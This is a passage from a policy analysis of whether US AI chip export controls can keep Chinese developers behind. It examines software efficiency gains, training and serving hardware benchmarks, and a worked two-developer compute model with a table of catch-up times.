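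Premise 1 is therefore well supported for serving many users at once and weak for training.

### Premise 2: some developers cannot get the chips

At least four Chinese companies probably trained on Blackwell chips, so the assumption that export controls deny Chinese developers this hardware is, taken literally, false for several of them. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) had already made a similar point about Hopper chips. It found that a team from the Chinese company Tencent had used A100s for an image generator, and that a paper apparently from another Tencent team listed eight H100s.

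Restricted developers still get fewer of the newest chips, later and at higher cost. This weaker claim is enough for the argument, but limited supply affects training and serving differently. A developer can rent a few thousand chips for two months, train a model and return them. A popular service needs chips every day, and more of them as its users increase, so it is hard to run on hardware that may stop arriving. Tao quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua as saying that Chinese companies that had planned to serve models on H200s must revise their plans now that Nvidia has stopped shipping the chips.

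The premise also applies to developers who aren't affected by export rules. A university group in California can legally buy a GB300 rack but usually can't afford one. Gupta and colleagues describe American academic laboratories as early examples of developers with the same problem, who use clever software to work around a shortage of good chips.

### Premise 3: software cannot supply the same gains

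*Whack-a-Chip* directly disputes this premise. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 52 billion active parameters, which Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent's documentation says the company trained the model on H20s, which it could buy without a licence at the time. Gupta and colleagues read the published training code to see how it had done so.

The code splits the parameters, gradients and optimizer data across all the chips, so no single chip has to hold the whole model. It uses 16-bit numbers (BF16) instead of 32-bit ones, and it lets GPUs in different servers exchange data without passing it through the host processors. Gupta and colleagues add that memory is the tightest limit in training large models, and that the H20 has 96 gigabytes, more than the H100's usual 80. They think each new performance threshold will fail as the previous ones did, because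 "software advancements are making old hardware increasingly useful".

The example shows that a capable laboratory can train a large model on H20s, but it is much weaker evidence of how much hardware that takes. Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but its 16-bit speed is only 15% of the H100's. Tencent reported about 7 trillion training tokens, so the run needed 6 × 52 billion × 7 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At 35% utilization, finishing in 60 days would take about 8,100 H20s or 1,200 H100s. The software made the run possible on H20s, but Tencent still needed nearly seven of them to match one H100.

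Every technique on their list also runs on an H100, usually faster. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out what follows when an efficiency gain reaches everyone. They distinguish two effects:

- The access effect lowers the cost of any given level of performance, so more developers can reach it.
- The performance effect lets each developer get more from the money it already spends.

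In one model, the developer that spends the most on computing reaches a new capability first. Efficiency gains later let a smaller developer afford that capability, but by then the same gains have helped the largest spender develop more advanced ones. Better software can therefore let a developer with old chips match last year's best models and still leave it just as far behind the current ones.

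#### Published software runs on the leader's chips too

DeepSeek's work is a good example, because the company publishes it. Nvidia lists DeepEP and DeepGEMM, which DeepSeek wrote for the H800, among the software that produced the GB300's results on V4-Pro.

New software may help the newest chips most. PyTorch reports that a GB300 served V4-Pro at about 2,200 tokens per second when the model was released in April 2026 and at about 11,200 in June, with each user receiving roughly 50 tokens per second in both cases. One of the changes was the 4-bit expert kernel, which needs Blackwell, so the software and hardware gains compounded.

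Engineers also tend to tune for the newest chips first, which makes older ones look worse than they are. Nvidia reports that the GB300 delivers roughly 80 times the H200's throughput per megawatt on Moonshot's Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes the H200's low performance partly to the model's size and partly to neglect, since K3 needs custom Hopper kernels that nobody had written. A developer with thousands of Hopper chips has good reason to write those kernels and could recover some of the difference. Context length is another example. Nvidia's earlier guide for V4-Pro limited the H200 to less than a tenth of the full context, but NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, which covers the model's August version, allows all of it.

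#### What software can still recover

Software improvements can help most when the goal is to answer one user as fast as possible. GPUs normally run thousands of small kernels for each token and lose time between them. TileRT, a program from the developers of TileLang, compiles the whole answer-writing phase into a single kernel that stays on the chip. In SemiAnalysis's tests with a GLM-5 model and 8,000-token prompts, TileRT on eight B200s gave a single user 340 tokens per second, compared with a best result of 181 for a GB300 rack with ordinary software. Two Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Z.ai, already use TileRT for premium services.

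TileRT serves one request at a time, which reduces its total output. It processed 160 tokens per second per GPU, while a GB300 set-up serving 12 requests processed about 240 per GPU and still gave each user 154 tokens per second. With shorter prompts and 8-bit weights, TileRT reached 494 tokens per second for one user, about a third of the limit set by the B200s' memory bandwidth. Software cannot exceed that limit, which is 1.67 times as high on a B200 as on an H200.

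Premise 3 is correct if "the same gains" means keeping up with a competitor that uses equally good software on better chips. Gupta and colleagues mostly argue that older chips are good enough to train strong models, which is a different claim. Both claims can be true, and which one matters depends on what the export controls are meant to achieve.

### An example with two developers

Suppose developer A has 16 units of effective compute and developer B has 4. A certain capability requires 64. Portable gains double both developers' effective compute every year. Every two years, a new chip that only A can buy doubles A's effective compute again. The number of chip-hours each developer can afford stays constant.

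A's effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × √2 = 2.83 a year and B's by a factor of 2. After four years, A has 16 × 2.83⁴ = 1,024 units and B has 4 × 2⁴ = 64. The ratio between them has risen from 4 to 16. The time each needs to reach the capability is

years = log(64 / starting compute) / log(yearly growth)

which gives 1.3 years for A and 4 years for B. The table changes one assumption at a time.

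| Case | Ratio after four years | A reaches the capability | B reaches the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable gains only | 4 | 2 years | 4 years |
| New chips for A only | 16 | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| New chips for both | 4 | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| New chips for A; B's software recovers half the gain | 8 | 1.3 years | 3.2 years |
| New chips for A at once, for B two years late | 8 | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
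| New chips for A only; B learns of half the portable gains | 64 | 1.3 years | 8 years |

("Half" is multiplicative here, so half of a doubling is a factor of 1.41.)

A's new chips quadruple the final ratio but do not delay B. B arrives after four years whether or not A has them, because B's date depends only on its own resources. Being refused the chips delays B by 16 months compared with the case where both can buy them. Doubling B's number of old chips at the start would recover 12 of those months.

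The last row shows that secrecy can matter more than hardware. A portable gain helps B only if B discovers it or somebody publishes it. If the leading American companies keep publishing little about how they train their models, some portable gains will help only the companies that found them.

### From a gap to a growing gap

The first three premises, even if true, imply only that a gap exists. The gap grows only if A's chips keep improving faster than B's. If B gets each generation two years late, the ratio rises once, from 4 to 8, and then stays there.

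US policy briefly resembled that case in early 2026, when the government offered to license the H200 while refusing Blackwell. But the policy set a fixed performance ceiling, so unless officials raise it, the best chip Chinese companies can import will stay about as fast as an H200 while Nvidia's newest chips improve. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, tested Vera Rubin, the next generation, on DeepSeek-R1 and measured five times the GB200's performance per dollar, even with early software. Nvidia's own preview on V4-Pro reports that Vera Rubin has up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens per second for each user. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result when Nvidia published it, and the speed target is near the GB300's limit, which favours the newer chip, as a similar target did in the comparison with the H200.

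Huawei is the main reason the gap might not keep growing at that pace. B also gets better chips if its domestic supplier releases them, as Huawei did with the Ascend 950. The gap therefore depends on how fast Huawei improves relative to Nvidia, including in how many chips it can make. On present evidence Nvidia is improving faster in serving, so the conclusion probably holds there for the next few years. In training, where a new chip generation adds much less per dollar, the number of chips each side can buy is likely to matter more than which techniques those chips support.

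### Matching the leader or reaching a fixed level

The best American models keep improving, so the ratio in the table is the relevant measure of whether a Chinese company can match them, and by that measure the weaker developer's prospects look poor. Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips, together with efforts to limit distillation, could widen the gap between the best Chinese and American models through 2027. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, also makes the present gap hard to interpret, because a model that learned from an American one may be better than its developer's own computing power would allow.

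The leader's large advantage in serving lowers its costs and speeds up reinforcement learning, which requires huge numbers of generated answers. But a rival that publishes its weights can partly avoid the cost disadvantage. American cloud companies can serve V4-Pro on GB300 racks even if DeepSeek cannot, so users outside China still get the lower price, though DeepSeek doesn't get the revenue.

For a fixed and possibly dangerous level of capability, such as substantial help with cyberattacks, the relevant figures are the dates in the table, not the ratio. Pilz and colleagues' access effect implies that portable gains will eventually bring any such level within reach of developers with old chips. Export controls can delay this, and because the leader gets there first, defenders have time to prepare. In the example, they have two years with portable gains alone and 2.7 years when only A gets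 new chips. The extra eight months arise entirely because A reaches the level sooner, so they help only if A tells others what its model can do or uses the time to build defences.

The serving advantage offers little protection once a dangerous model exists. A tenfold saving matters to a company with millions of users, but a small group that wants to misuse a model may need only a few servers. At such low loads, Quilici and colleagues found the H200 competitive per dollar with the B200. The shortage of newer chips would limit a group much more if it wanted to run thousands of agents at once.
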